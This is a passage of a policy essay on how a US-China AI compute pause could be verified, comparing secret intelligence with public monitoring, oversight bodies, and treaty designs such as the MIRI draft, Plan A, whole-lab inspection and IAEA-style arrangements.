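The committee's first report appeared in July 2004, almost 16 months after the invasion. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. Its findings on Iran and North Korea stayed classified, according to the Arms Control Association, so the public could not tell whether the agencies had made similar mistakes there.

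The committee did not finish comparing officials' speeches with the intelligence until June 2008. Crail reports that it found many general claims about Iraq's weapons consistent with the intelligence but several specific ones unsupported, such as the claim that Iraq had underground weapons plants that could survive ordinary air strikes. The report also warned that the executive branch can declassify what helps its case and keep the rest secret. Some Republican members called the investigation politically motivated.

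Voters had to judge Bush in November 2004, more than three years before the committee finished, and they re-elected him. The documents were also slow to appear. When the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, requested the estimate, the CIA sent 93 pages, only 14 of which contained any text. The agency had also wanted to remove about half of the Senate's first report but settled for 16 percent, according to press reports cited in the National Security Archive's *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004).

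### Pressure on analysts

The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments about Iraq's weapons, and the 2005 commission reached a similar conclusion. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) argues that the commission's findings contradict its conclusion. The commission found, for example, that one CIA analyst had to leave the agency's weapons analysis center after pressing for a new look at the claims about chemical weapons, but it called this bad management.

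A leader can also get a slanted answer by asking a slanted question. In 2002 the head of analysis at the CIA asked for a speculative paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda that stretched the evidence as far as it would go. The paper described its approach as "purposefully aggressive", and the agency's regional experts did not share its conclusions. Within days somebody complained to the CIA's ombudsman that the paper was misleading. Pentagon staff objected instead that it was too cautious. In a critique that went to the defence secretary, they praised the paper's evidence but advised ignoring the CIA's interpretation.

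During a compute pause, a president might reasonably ask how large a GPU cluster China could be hiding. The answer would be an upper limit, but other officials who saw it without the question could mistake it for an estimate of what China actually had.

In March 2025 President Trump claimed that Venezuela's government was directing an invasion of the United States by the gang Tren de Aragua. He used this claim to deport alleged members without the normal legal process. On 7 April the National Intelligence Council, which writes US intelligence agencies' joint assessments, concluded that Venezuela "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang, though FBI analysts thought some Venezuelan officials had helped its members migrate.

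In May the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump's Venezuela-gang claims* (2025) quotes Gabbard's deputy chief of staff as saying they had "politicized intelligence". The Florida broadcaster WOKV reported that Gabbard's office also said they had opposed Trump, but gave no examples. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Gabbard was punishing them for an inconvenient report. A former colleague called Collins a real expert on China and Langan-Riekhof a gifted analyst.

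The public evidence doesn't show why Gabbard dismissed them. Even if her explanation was sincere, an analyst who had to contradict a president's claim that China was cheating on a compute pause would remember the timing. Outsiders could at least compare the assessment with Trump's claim, because the *Washington Post* had revealed the assessment's existence and a press freedom group had obtained a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. Without the leak and the request, the dismissals would have looked like ordinary staff changes.

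### An accusation about DeepSeek's chips

American officials have already made an accusation about hidden AI chips without publishing evidence. On 23 February 2026 a senior official told Reuters that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US export controls bar from China. The official said the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, but would not explain how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained them. DeepSeek did not respond, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).

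Outsiders had little means of checking the accusation, because the report gave no address and Inner Mongolia is larger than France and Germany combined. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs that it had used American chips, so researchers who examined the model and found no such signs would not have disproved the accusation. Former officials were already using it to argue about policy. One said it showed that exporting any AI chips to China was dangerous.

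In November, researchers found fingerprints of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). This independent evidence makes the accusation more credible. A fingerprint can indicate what kind of chip a developer used, but not where the chip was. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, so the chips need not have been smuggled into Inner Mongolia.

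A simple calculation shows how much an unsupported accusation is worth to a citizen. Suppose that before any announcement there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has a covert site. If the site exists, the agencies find it and announce it 80 percent of the time. If it doesn't, they announce one by mistake 5 percent of the time. After an announcement, the chance that the site is real is:

0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64 percent

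Now suppose the citizen believes that in 30 percent of cases the government would make the accusation for political reasons, whatever the agencies had found. An announcement would then follow 86 percent of the time if the site existed and 33.5 percent of the time if it did not, so after an announcement the chance that the site is real would be only 22 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that distrust also harms an honest government, which might have excellent evidence of a violation and still fail to persuade most people at home or abroad.

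### What legislators can do

In the United States, both houses of Congress have had intelligence committees since the 1970s, and the law requires the president to keep them "fully and currently informed". The committees set the agencies' budgets, hold closed hearings and can demand documents. For especially sensitive covert actions, however, the president may tell only eight congressional leaders. Secretly sabotaging a foreign data center could easily qualify, so as few as eight legislators might know of the attack or the finding behind it.

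A legislator who knows a secret is also not allowed to use it to correct a public falsehood. Senator Richard Durbin, who was on the committee in 2002, had asked for the Iraq estimate and a public summary. In 2007 he told the Senate that the public statements had not matched what he was hearing in secret, but his oath of secrecy had stopped him from saying so.

In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden publicly asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew that was untrue but could not say so, and the public found out only when Edward Snowden leaked documents three months later.

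The committees also depend on the executive for information. In its Iraq inquiry, the Senate committee asked for the relevant daily intelligence briefings to the president, and the White House refused, so the committee could not fully determine what the agencies had told policymakers. The Senate committee can vote to publish classified information, but if the president objects, the full Senate has to decide.

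The United Kingdom has a single Intelligence and Security Committee, with nine members from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates the members and Parliament appoints them. A 2013 law extended the committee's powers to past operations, but it still has little access to current ones, and ministers can withhold some material. The prime minister receives its reports before publication. In October 2019, Boris Johnson received one on Russian interference, but it was not published until July 2020, after he had won a general election.

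British oversight did not prevent a failure like the American one. The government published a dossier on Iraqi weapons in September 2002. Two years later, an official review found that the dossier had left out warnings about how thin the evidence was. In 2016, 13 years after the invasion, the Chilcot inquiry concluded that the government had presented its judgments about Iraq's weapons "with a certainty that was not justified".

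Chinese citizens have no comparable check. The Communist Party controls the Ministry of State Security, the legislature, the courts and the press. A 2017 law requires citizens and organisations to assist intelligence work and gives them a right to report abuses, but only to bodies that answer to the party. No Chinese opposition politician could demand the evidence behind an accusation against the United States, and a Chinese journalist who looked for a secret GPU cluster could go to prison for revealing state secrets.

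Oversight would therefore add to the exposure that open countries already face from their public records. If the United States cheated, China might learn of it from a leak or a hostile committee chair, while American agencies would have to discover Chinese cheating for themselves.

### How a violation could stay hidden

Verification by agencies also depends on governments wanting to find violations and act on them. *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* (Morales, 2026) describes a report that American officials had planned to put DeepSeek on a trade blacklist for supporting China's military and intelligence services. The White House held back to avoid raising tensions with China. The decision may have been sensible diplomacy, but the public learned of it only from the press.

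Accounts also conflict over whether the Commerce Department has blocked investigations into smuggled chips. In early December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported claims that commerce secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had obstructed such cases, and that some investigators had turned to the FBI instead. Two weeks earlier, however, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) had said in a joint statement that the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations into semiconductor smuggling.

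The same statement gave a timeline of the investigation into Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that may have lost track of some 50,000 Nvidia GPUs. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and inspected the company's premises in June 2025, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal case. Both accounts could be partly true, because a department can prosecute some smugglers and protect others. Lutnick is due to testify to Congress on 17 December, where he will at least have to answer questions in public. That would be less likely if an intelligence agency ran the investigations.

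An agency would have even less reason to expose a violation by its own side. In Mississippi, a Defense Department official defended a data center's power plant in court because the armed forces use xAI's Grok model. If a pause threatened a model that analysts or soldiers relied on, the government using the model would also be judging whether it complied. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten worried most that an American intelligence or military agency would secretly break a pause whatever the public wanted, and cited Snowden's revelations as a precedent.

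China's agencies would look for American violations, but another reader suggested that both governments might cheat, each assuming that the other was cheating too. They could deliberately negotiate weak monitoring and leave the public with a pause that existed only on paper. This is speculation, but rivals have kept each other's secrets before. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson describes how Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft in the Korean War. American leaders knew, but both governments kept quiet because they feared that publicity would force them into a larger war.

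That silence may have prevented a disaster in Korea. In a compute pause, similar silence would let both countries continue the development the pause was meant to stop. Intelligence agencies can catch a rival government cheating, but they have no duty to tell the people that government is deceiving.

### What the US government may collect at home

Agencies searching for hidden chips would also look through the records of ordinary companies and customers. The phone records program that Clapper had denied shows how secret oversight can allow surveillance that is very intrusive and not very useful. A secret court had approved the program and the intelligence committees knew about it, but in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise it. A federal privacy board had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

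In *Compute Monitoring* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology), Lu (2025) examines how much the US Constitution would let the government learn from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. One limit is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government but doesn't restrict private companies. But if a cloud company searches a customer's data mainly to help the government, courts may treat the company as a government agent.

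Constitutional privacy protection also depends on the kind of data. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that people have no constitutional privacy in the phone numbers they dial, because they voluntarily give those numbers to the phone company. Lu argues that records of how much computing power a customer bought and used would probably be unprotected for the same reason. The contents of encrypted files would probably be protected. In 2018 the court protected phone location records partly because people can hardly avoid creating them. Customers who encrypt their files have also made a deliberate effort to keep them private. No court has settled the question for cloud data.

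The First Amendment limits what the government can make companies say. Lu thinks courts would probably accept a duty to report plain facts, such as the time and size of a training run. They might object if a company had to judge whether a customer's model could be dangerous, since that is an opinion.

Forcing a company to write software that decrypts its customers' data would be even harder to defend. Courts have treated encryption code as speech, and Lu argues that such an order would make a company contradict its own promises about privacy. Apple made this argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted it to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never ruled on it.

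| What the government asks for | Probable outcome, according to Lu |
|---|---|
| A customer's name, address and payment details | Allowed |
| The computing power a customer used, and when | Allowed |
| A company's opinion of whether a model is dangerous | Open to challenge as compelled speech |
| The contents of encrypted files | Protected, so the government would probably need a warrant |
| New software to decrypt all customers' data | Unconstitutional |

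A compute pause looks relatively promising by this standard because its main limits are quantities. Verifiers could multiply the number of chips a customer used by their speed and the hours they ran to get an upper limit on the size of a training run, without reading any files. They would need more information to tell training from inference, or to find a developer who had split one run between several accounts. Lu acknowledges that data raising fewer privacy concerns may also reveal less about the real danger. Better on-chip instruments could ease this trade-off by reporting only what verifiers need.

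These protections mostly don't apply abroad. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search of a foreigner's property abroad. American agencies would therefore have more legal freedom to break into Huawei's computers in Inner Mongolia than into Oracle's in Texas. If China's agencies had similar freedom abroad, each government would learn about the other's data centers partly by methods its own courts would forbid at home.

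### Countries without spy satellites

Most governments would lack the satellites and informants to judge compliance themselves. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues puts the United States and China on an Executive Council that governs the agreement and could later admit others. It also gives special weight to those two countries' own verification efforts. The reason is practical, since a pause is impossible without the two countries, but others would have to restrict their chips and perhaps impose sanctions based on judgments they could not test.

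A smaller country could ask an ally for intelligence, but allies often share conclusions without the evidence behind them. Several governments may also seem to confirm a claim when they all rely on the same source. In February 2003 US secretary of state Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The claim came mainly from an Iraqi informant whom German intelligence had questioned but the CIA had not been able to interview. He admitted in 2011 that he had made it up.

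In 2003 Chile, Mexico, Angola and other members of the Security Council could compare Powell's claims with the inspectors' reports, and many of them asked for more time. The inspectors used intelligence from about a dozen countries and checked it on site. If intelligence agencies alone verified a compute pause, an undecided government would have no inspectors' reports to compare with the agencies' claims, and would often have to choose which great power to believe.

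### What secrecy protects

Defenders of secret verification have a good argument that publishing evidence can expose its sources. A covert project might employ only a few hundred people with the necessary skills, so if the United States published a floor plan or the date of a chip delivery, Chinese investigators could work out who had known it. The agencies would lose the informant, who might be imprisoned or killed, and other people would be less willing to inform. Publishing an intercepted message could also end access to later ones, because the people who sent it can change their encryption once they learn it has been read.

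Secrecy can also give leaders time to ask the other side about a suspicious site before the public learns of it and compromise looks weak. The site may turn out to belong to a company that misunderstood the rules.

Secret verification can still be accountable. Citizens already let elected leaders make many decisions using classified information, and can vote them out afterwards. Legislators cleared to see the evidence can test it much more thoroughly than the public could. The Senate committee's Iraq inquiry interviewed over 200 people and obtained more than 30,000 pages of documents, which no group of outside researchers could have done. The committee had a Republican chairman during a Republican presidency, yet its members approved a report that severely criticised the agencies.

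But the inquiry took a year and came after the war. Elections are even less precise, since voters choose between candidates on dozens of issues at once. Accountability after the fact may deter leaders from lying, but it cannot restore a data center that a government bombed by mistake or undo a training run that a government chose to ignore.

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar accepts that states need secrets but argues that citizens cannot tell whether officials are using secrecy to protect the country or to protect themselves. Giving legislators or judges access doesn't fully solve this, because they also work in secret and the public then has to trust them as well. Judges also tend to defer to officials, who know more about national security.

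Sagar concludes that unauthorised leaks are an important but troubling check. Leakers are unelected, they choose what to reveal, and they may have their own motives. He therefore thinks a leak is justified only under strict conditions, including clear evidence of serious wrongdoing and an effort to limit the harm. A compute pause that relied on leaks to keep agencies honest would depend on somebody breaking the law at the right moment. This check would work much better in the United States than in China.

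Protecting sources doesn't justify everything that governments keep secret, either. In the Iraq estimate, phrases such as "we judge" and the Air Force's doubts about drones could not have identified an informant. An agency can often publish how confident it is, and whether other agencies disagree, without revealing how it knows. Details of a disagreement might give a violator its cover story, so there would sometimes be good reason to withhold them, but that concern hardly justifies presenting a disputed judgment as fact.

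### Who checks the public monitors?

Public monitors are not accountable in the usual sense either. Nobody elects them, no committee reviews their work, and a private donor can decide which countries or companies they study. Their main advantage is that others can repeat their analysis. They also cannot impose sanctions or order an attack, so their conclusions can't do much harm unless a government adopts them.

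Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, discusses amateur and independent nuclear analysts in *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* (2022). She sees benefits in having more people look for secret facilities, especially people who can share what they find. But anyone can join in, whatever their skill, and a wrong answer can spread before anyone corrects it. Intelligence officers may then have to spend time disproving it. A public discovery during a crisis could also take away the privacy that leaders need to back down.

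Her warning applies to AI chips. Epoch AI has published corrections of its own mistakes, such as counting some of Oracle's chips twice. The American agencies did not do this in the months before the Iraq war. But no rule requires a public monitor to publish corrections, and a less careful group could leave an error online for years or delete it without explanation.

Funding can give monitors conflicts of interest. In January 2025 Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open about OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch AI had built for AI models. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the time OpenAI announced o3, a model that had set a record on the test. FrontierMath had nothing to do with locating chips, but Epoch AI also estimates the computing power of OpenAI and its competitors. Other monitors want a particular policy.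 MIRI and the Existential Risk Observatory, for example, campaign to restrict AI development.

An intelligence agency can also hide its role in a claim by having a public monitor publish it, as Israel may have done when an Iranian exile group exposed the Natanz nuclear site. A similar tip about a Chinese data center might be accurate, but the public would mistake a government's selective disclosure for an independent discovery. Even researchers who published all their evidence could not show what the agency had withheld from them.

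Public evidence is also hard for most people to check. Checking a claim about a GPU cluster may require expensive satellite images, knowledge of cooling equipment, and sales estimates that research firms charge for. Few people have all three, and many of those who do use the same data or know one another. If they all accepted the same mistaken estimate of Huawei's sales, an ordinary voter would depend on them almost as much as on the CIA.

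## How could public and secret verification be combined?

Several designs for an AI agreement would combine public monitoring, secret intelligence and inspections. They differ mainly in who collects the evidence, who sees it, who judges compliance and what the public learns.

Uppsala University (2026) found that the two countries inspected each other in 95 percent of bilateral arms control treaties. The alternatives are to create a new inspectorate or to borrow an existing one. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches*, recommend starting with bilateral oversight of AI companies and building towards an international inspectorate. A compute pause fits neither pattern neatly, because two countries would dominate it but almost every country would have to obey it.

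### The MIRI draft

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and keep the records. It would answer to the US-Chinese Executive Council, which would appoint and could dismiss the body's director.

Within 120 days, each government would give the technical body a register of every cluster above the 16-chip limit, listing each cluster's address, the number and type of its chips, and their serial numbers where available. The technical body would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments, which would also use their intelligence agencies to do their own verification. Other governments could submit intelligence in confidence but would have no right to see all of the results.

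Whistleblowers could report to the technical body or to any government. The draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevented them from reporting, forbid retaliation, and require governments to offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues point out that the main nuclear treaty has no such protections.

They also set deadlines for registering existing chips. Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents would come under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. These deadlines roughly match the time a cluster of each size would need to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume that a violator would use low numerical precision, which doubles an H100's speed. A thousand H100s would then take about 12 days, a hundred would take 117 days, and sixteen would take two years.

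Scher and colleagues also rate methods for checking that another country has registered everything. They rate satellites as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 or more chips, but only somewhat useful at 1,000. They rate sales records and whistleblowers as very useful even for clusters of sixteen chips. These ratings are untested, and smuggled or domestically made chips would make sales records less useful. If the ratings are roughly right, finding small sites depends mostly on sales records and whistleblowers.

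Inspectors would need good leads, because the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year on one party's territory. Parshall's larger estimate includes roughly 3,700 American buildings with steady electricity use, which foreign inspectors would need about 185 years to visit at that rate. American officials could visit them much faster, but China would then have to trust their reports or find a reason to pick the right building for a challenge inspection.

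Once the Council approved a challenge inspection, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, foreign officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host country and the country that requested the inspection would have to approve the inspectors.

The greatest weakness is that the Council can approve an inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could block any inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Even so, no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so an easier rule would not guarantee that anyone used it.

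Another version of the treaty, in *Article X* of If Anyone Builds It, requires only a majority of the Council. With two members, a majority still means both of them, so the change would matter only if the Council grew. The United States and China might then refuse to let smaller countries outvote them.

The consensus rule also appears to cover the compliance finding, in which case the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. The two could also agree to overlook each other's violations, and no other country could force an inspection or a finding.

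The draft does not require the Council to publish its findings, so the public could first learn of a violation from an attack. A government with "credible evidence" of forbidden development may sabotage or bomb the hardware as a last resort, without waiting for a finding. It must then publish a statement giving its target, its purpose and what would make it stop, but it need not publish the evidence. The Council would review the attack afterwards, again by consensus.

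### Plan A

In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would also locate and audit each other's chips. Other countries would join as observers with little real voting power, according to *Introducing Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, say that each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator.

The public would learn far more under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, than under the MIRI draft. The plan recommends making nearly all AI research public as it happens. Companies would train models only in special data centers, where American and Chinese auditors would make sure that the machines logged everything. Code, experiments and the AI systems' written reasoning would go into a database that anyone could query. The model weights and some of the data would stay in a second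 database that no human could read directly.

To prevent theft of model weights, a data center could limit its outgoing data to about one megabyte per second and copy all of it to a public archive. The limit alone would not be enough for models of today's size, because a thief using the whole connection could send out two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, in 23 days. Someone would also have to notice that the outgoing data contained a disguised model.

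The supplement estimates that total openness would leak about 67 percent of new algorithms to covert projects. The figure would be 47 percent if auditors published only redacted reports, and 14 percent if researchers could not leave the site. The supplement calls these estimates very rough. It accepts the greater leakage from total openness, arguing that bad regulation is a bigger concern than covert projects and that outside experts would catch mistakes that a few officials would miss.

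A strict compute pause would lose much of this benefit. The supplement's most restrictive option bans all large-scale AI research, which would leave little research to publish. Governments would verify the ban through declarations and physical inspections, and separate publication rules would determine whether outsiders could check either. A cap that still allowed some large training runs would leave more for the public to examine.

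A critic of the AI Futures Project also faults Plan A for not explaining how governments would settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators think it is safe and American regulators disagree, so the two presidents bargain with, threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban. The critic objects that agreements are supposed to replace this kind of contest with a procedure, and doubts the omission is an accident, because any tie-breaking rule that suited the United States would probably not suit China.

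One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The author also argued that openness would be an improvement even if governments had to settle each case as it came up. That may be true, but a government would want to know the procedure before giving a rival the means to cripple its data centers, as Plan A requires.

A compute pause would avoid some of these disputes because its main limits are numbers. The presidents would only have to agree on whether a training run had passed 10^27 FLOP, not on whether an idea was dangerous. But the numbers would still need interpretation. If sales records show 3,000 more chips than inspectors can find, the difference could come from a clerical error, broken hardware or a covert site. The people who decide which it is may know that their answer will embarrass their own government.

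Total openness about research would not give users much privacy either. Under Plan A, governments could monitor most of what people asked AI systems to do. According to the critic, only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could run with a full guarantee that nobody stored the users' data, while the cap for computing with no such guarantee is a million times higher. The author replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of computing were private.

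The transparency supplement concedes that governments could still hide things if the United States and China colluded. Public logs help against this because outsiders would notice if the logs stopped or contradicted each other. But outsiders could not see a data center that both governments had agreed to leave out.

### Inspectors inside AI companies

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety argue that an agreement need not wait for new monitoring technology. They propose whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would each work inside the other country's leading AI companies.

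The inspectors could walk through data centers, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of what the chips were doing, but they could not change anything. Choussat and Khoja say that companies already collect most of this information, and that many record their employees' screens and keystrokes. AI systems could help the inspectors search it.

This is probably the best design for catching forbidden training at a known company. An operator can disguise what a chip is computing, but would find it much harder to keep hundreds of employees from mentioning a secret project in any message or meeting. Inspectors could also enforce limits that no outside instrument can measure, such as a ban on certain kinds of post-training.

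On-site inspection would do much less to find covert sites, because no inspectors would be stationed there. Choussat and Khoja would look for these sites using chipmakers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data. They consider chip production very hard to hide, but the dispute over Huawei's output shows how widely estimates can differ without production records.

The inspectors would see nearly everything a company knows. Choussat and Khoja argue that rivals can steal most of this information anyway, through hackers, bribed employees or staff who change jobs. But inspectors would have steady, legal access to all of it, unlike spies, who usually get only part of it and risk arrest. Choussat and Khoja compare their plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's nuclear warheads, though those warheads were covered and the inspectors did not read the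 designs.

The proposal also leaves open who would judge compliance and what the public would learn. If the inspectors reported only to their own governments, citizens would be no better able to check an accusation based on inspections than one based on spying.

### How the IAEA uses secret intelligence

The IAEA has combined secret and open evidence for decades. Its inspectors visit more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and it has over 1,400 surveillance cameras. Member states also give it intelligence in confidence. Its staff see the evidence, its 35-member Board of Governors decides whether a state has complied, and the public can usually read the agency's main reports.

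An early test came in 1992, when the agency's samples suggested that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. The United States supplied satellite pictures of two suspected waste sites, and in February 1993 the Board saw them in a closed session. The agency demanded a special inspection, which North Korea refused. That April the Board found North Korea in breach, a finding that neither North Korea nor the United States could have vetoed.

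In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that governments often want to expose a violation but fear revealing how they know about it. An international body that can keep secrets gives them a way to expose it without making their sources public. They found that after the IAEA improved its protection of intelligence, states shared more with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The fall is harder to attribute to the reforms, because inspectors gained wider powers in the same decade and the Cold War had ended.

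Carnegie and Carson also warn that states with good intelligence gain influence over the agency because they choose which violations to report. In a compute pause, the United States could pass on everything it knew about Chinese clusters while withholding what it knew about an ally's.

Confidential evidence is also hard for the accused to answer. In 2008 the IAEA asked Iran about documents that seemed to describe work on a nuclear warhead. The agency had much of this material only in electronic form, and the governments that supplied it did not let the agency give Iran copies. Iran called the documents forgeries. In 2003, by contrast, the IAEA was able to expose the fake Niger documents because it had received the documents themselves.

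The Board also cannot control what happens after a finding. On 12 June 2025 it voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day.

### Shared sensors and the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 handles evidence in almost the opposite way. Every member state can receive the same raw data and analysis from the treaty's organisation in Vienna. The organisation runs about 300 stations and laboratories around the world to detect explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and to sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

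The organisation reports where and when an event happened and how strong it was. Governments then judge whether it was a nuclear test, and may add their own intelligence. A small country can therefore check an American accusation against measurements that the United States did not make. Researchers can also apply for access to the data.

Shared data does not always settle a dispute, as the suspected Chinese test of 2020 showed. Inspectors could visit the site only if the treaty were in force, and it is not, partly because the United States and China have never ratified it. Host countries can also withhold data from their own stations. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian air-sampling stations stopped sending data for days.

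A compute pause could use similar shared sensors at declared data centers. They could measure a building's power use and network traffic and send identical data to every party, so that no government could alter the record unnoticed. Covert sites would be harder to detect, because a GPU cluster sends no signal across borders comparable to the shaking from an underground explosion.

Satellites can detect some of the heat from a data center, and an international body could own the satellites. France proposed a satellite monitoring agency to the United Nations in 1978, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not support it. Such an agency would help most countries that have no spy satellites and reduce the advantage of the countries that do.

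### Counting from space by agreement

Governments can also make satellite pictures more informative by agreeing to expose equipment to view. In *Inspections Without Inspectors*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes this as a temporary replacement for New START, because Russia opposes foreign inspectors. Each country would paint codes on its bombers and mobile launchers and open its missile silos when a satellite passed overhead. It could also uncover the warheads on its missiles, although nobody could tell a real warhead from a decoy in a satellite picture.

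The 1979 SALT II agreement is a partial precedent for the proposal. The US Senate never ratified it, but the United States and the Soviet Union observed its limits until 1986 and checked each other mainly with satellites and other intelligence. Commercial satellites could now take many of the same pictures. If governments published the times when the silos would open, researchers could buy images and do their own count.

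Operators can't open a roof to show which chips are inside, but they could give a similar demonstration by switching off a cluster at an agreed time while a heat-sensing satellite passed over. This would show that the building could go cold on request, but not what its chips did the rest of the time.

Governments could also use a counting rule that treats every data center as if it held the best chips its power supply could run, much as New START counted each bomber as one warhead whatever it carried. If Huawei's four Horinger buildings had as much computing power per megawatt as OpenAI's site in Abilene, their 286 megawatts would count as about 355,000 H100-equivalents. Cottier and Bye estimated that the three buildings already running had only 81,000. Outsiders could easily check the rule, and Huawei would have a good reason to invite inspectors who could confirm a lower number. But the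 rule would have to change whenever a better chip appeared.

### Telling the public part of the truth

Under any of these designs, governments can ease the conflict between transparency and security by disclosing only some facts or by delaying disclosure.

Under New START, the United States published both countries' total numbers of missiles, bombers and warheads, while the details of each base stayed confidential. A compute pause could similarly publish each country's total in H100-equivalents and keep the details of each site confidential. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes an early stage in which governments would voluntarily disclose how many large data centers they had, and the United States and China would tell each other the locations in confidence.

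Outsiders could compare the declared totals with estimates of chip production, but only roughly. Epoch AI's figures put China's stock at between 1.4 and 2.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a wide range mostly because nobody knows how many chips were smuggled in. A declaration of 1.5 million would look plausible even if China had 2.5 million.

Delayed release works best when the secret loses its value quickly. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often give its maker a fixed time, commonly 90 days, before they publish. Public monitors could similarly give inspectors a few weeks to visit a suspect site before publishing what they found. Inspectors could publish their own reports after six months, which would still leave time to act against a cluster of 65,000 H100s that needed a year to exceed a 10^27 FLOP limit. A delay does little to protect an informant who still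 lives in the country.

Sealed declarations let a government commit to a list of its data centers without showing it. The government runs the list through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the list or write a different list that produces the same string. If someone later finds a data center, the government can reveal the site's entry and prove that it was on the original list, but it cannot quietly add a site that was missing.

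The government would hash each entry separately, together with a random number so that outsiders could not test guessed addresses. It would then combine the results in pairs until one string remained. With 1,000 sites, it could prove that any one of them was on the list by revealing that entry and about ten other strings. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a similar scheme in 2019, in which a country such as North Korea might declare all its nuclear sites at once and reveal them step by step. A sealed list can still be false or incomplete, so inspectors have to check it.

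Reviewers with security clearances could also examine the secret evidence and tell the public whether it supports the official conclusion. The AI industry already has a small example in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and recently reviewed the risks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for a public report.

One of METR's staff describes METR's experience in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. METR had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a particular risk, and lawyers and press officers checked the answers. The companies could remove anything from the published version. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When they could finally talk to other experts, those experts raised many points the small group had missed.

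Reviewers of a compute pause would need more freedom than that. They should be able to choose their own questions, and no government should be able to remove their conclusion or a dissent. They would also need some way to show that a passage rejected for publication concerned an intelligence source and was not merely embarrassing. Sealing the full report and publishing a hash of it would at least let historians check later that it had not been altered.

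Machines could do part of the reviewers' work. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a data center that both sides would verify, where programs could check sensitive records and release only the result. A company could show, without giving a rival its code, that it had done no forbidden training. Both governments would first have to trust the building, its chips and the checking program.

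### How the designs compare

The table rates how each design would perform in a compute pause. The ratings are judgments, because nobody has tried any of these designs on AI chips. The entries for the IAEA and the test-ban network rate how an organisation with similar rules would perform.

| Design | Detection | Exposure of secrets | Can the public contest a finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Strong at declared sites, weaker at covert ones because either power can block an inspection | High towards the United States and China, low towards the public | Hardly: the Council need not publish findings or evidence |
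| Plan A | Strong at licensed sites, uncertain at covert ones | Very high: most research becomes public | Yes for research, less so for covert sites |
| Whole-lab inspection | Very strong inside known companies, weak elsewhere | Very high towards the rival government | No, unless the inspectors publish |
| IAEA model | Good when states share intelligence and the host admits inspectors | Moderate: staff protect what they see | Partly: reports are public, but some evidence is not |
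| Test-ban model | Good at declared sites with sensors, poor at covert ones | Low to moderate, depending on what the sensors record | Largely: every member gets the same data |
| Agreed satellite monitoring | Good for large buildings, poor for small ones and for what the chips are doing | Low | Largely: outsiders can buy similar pictures |

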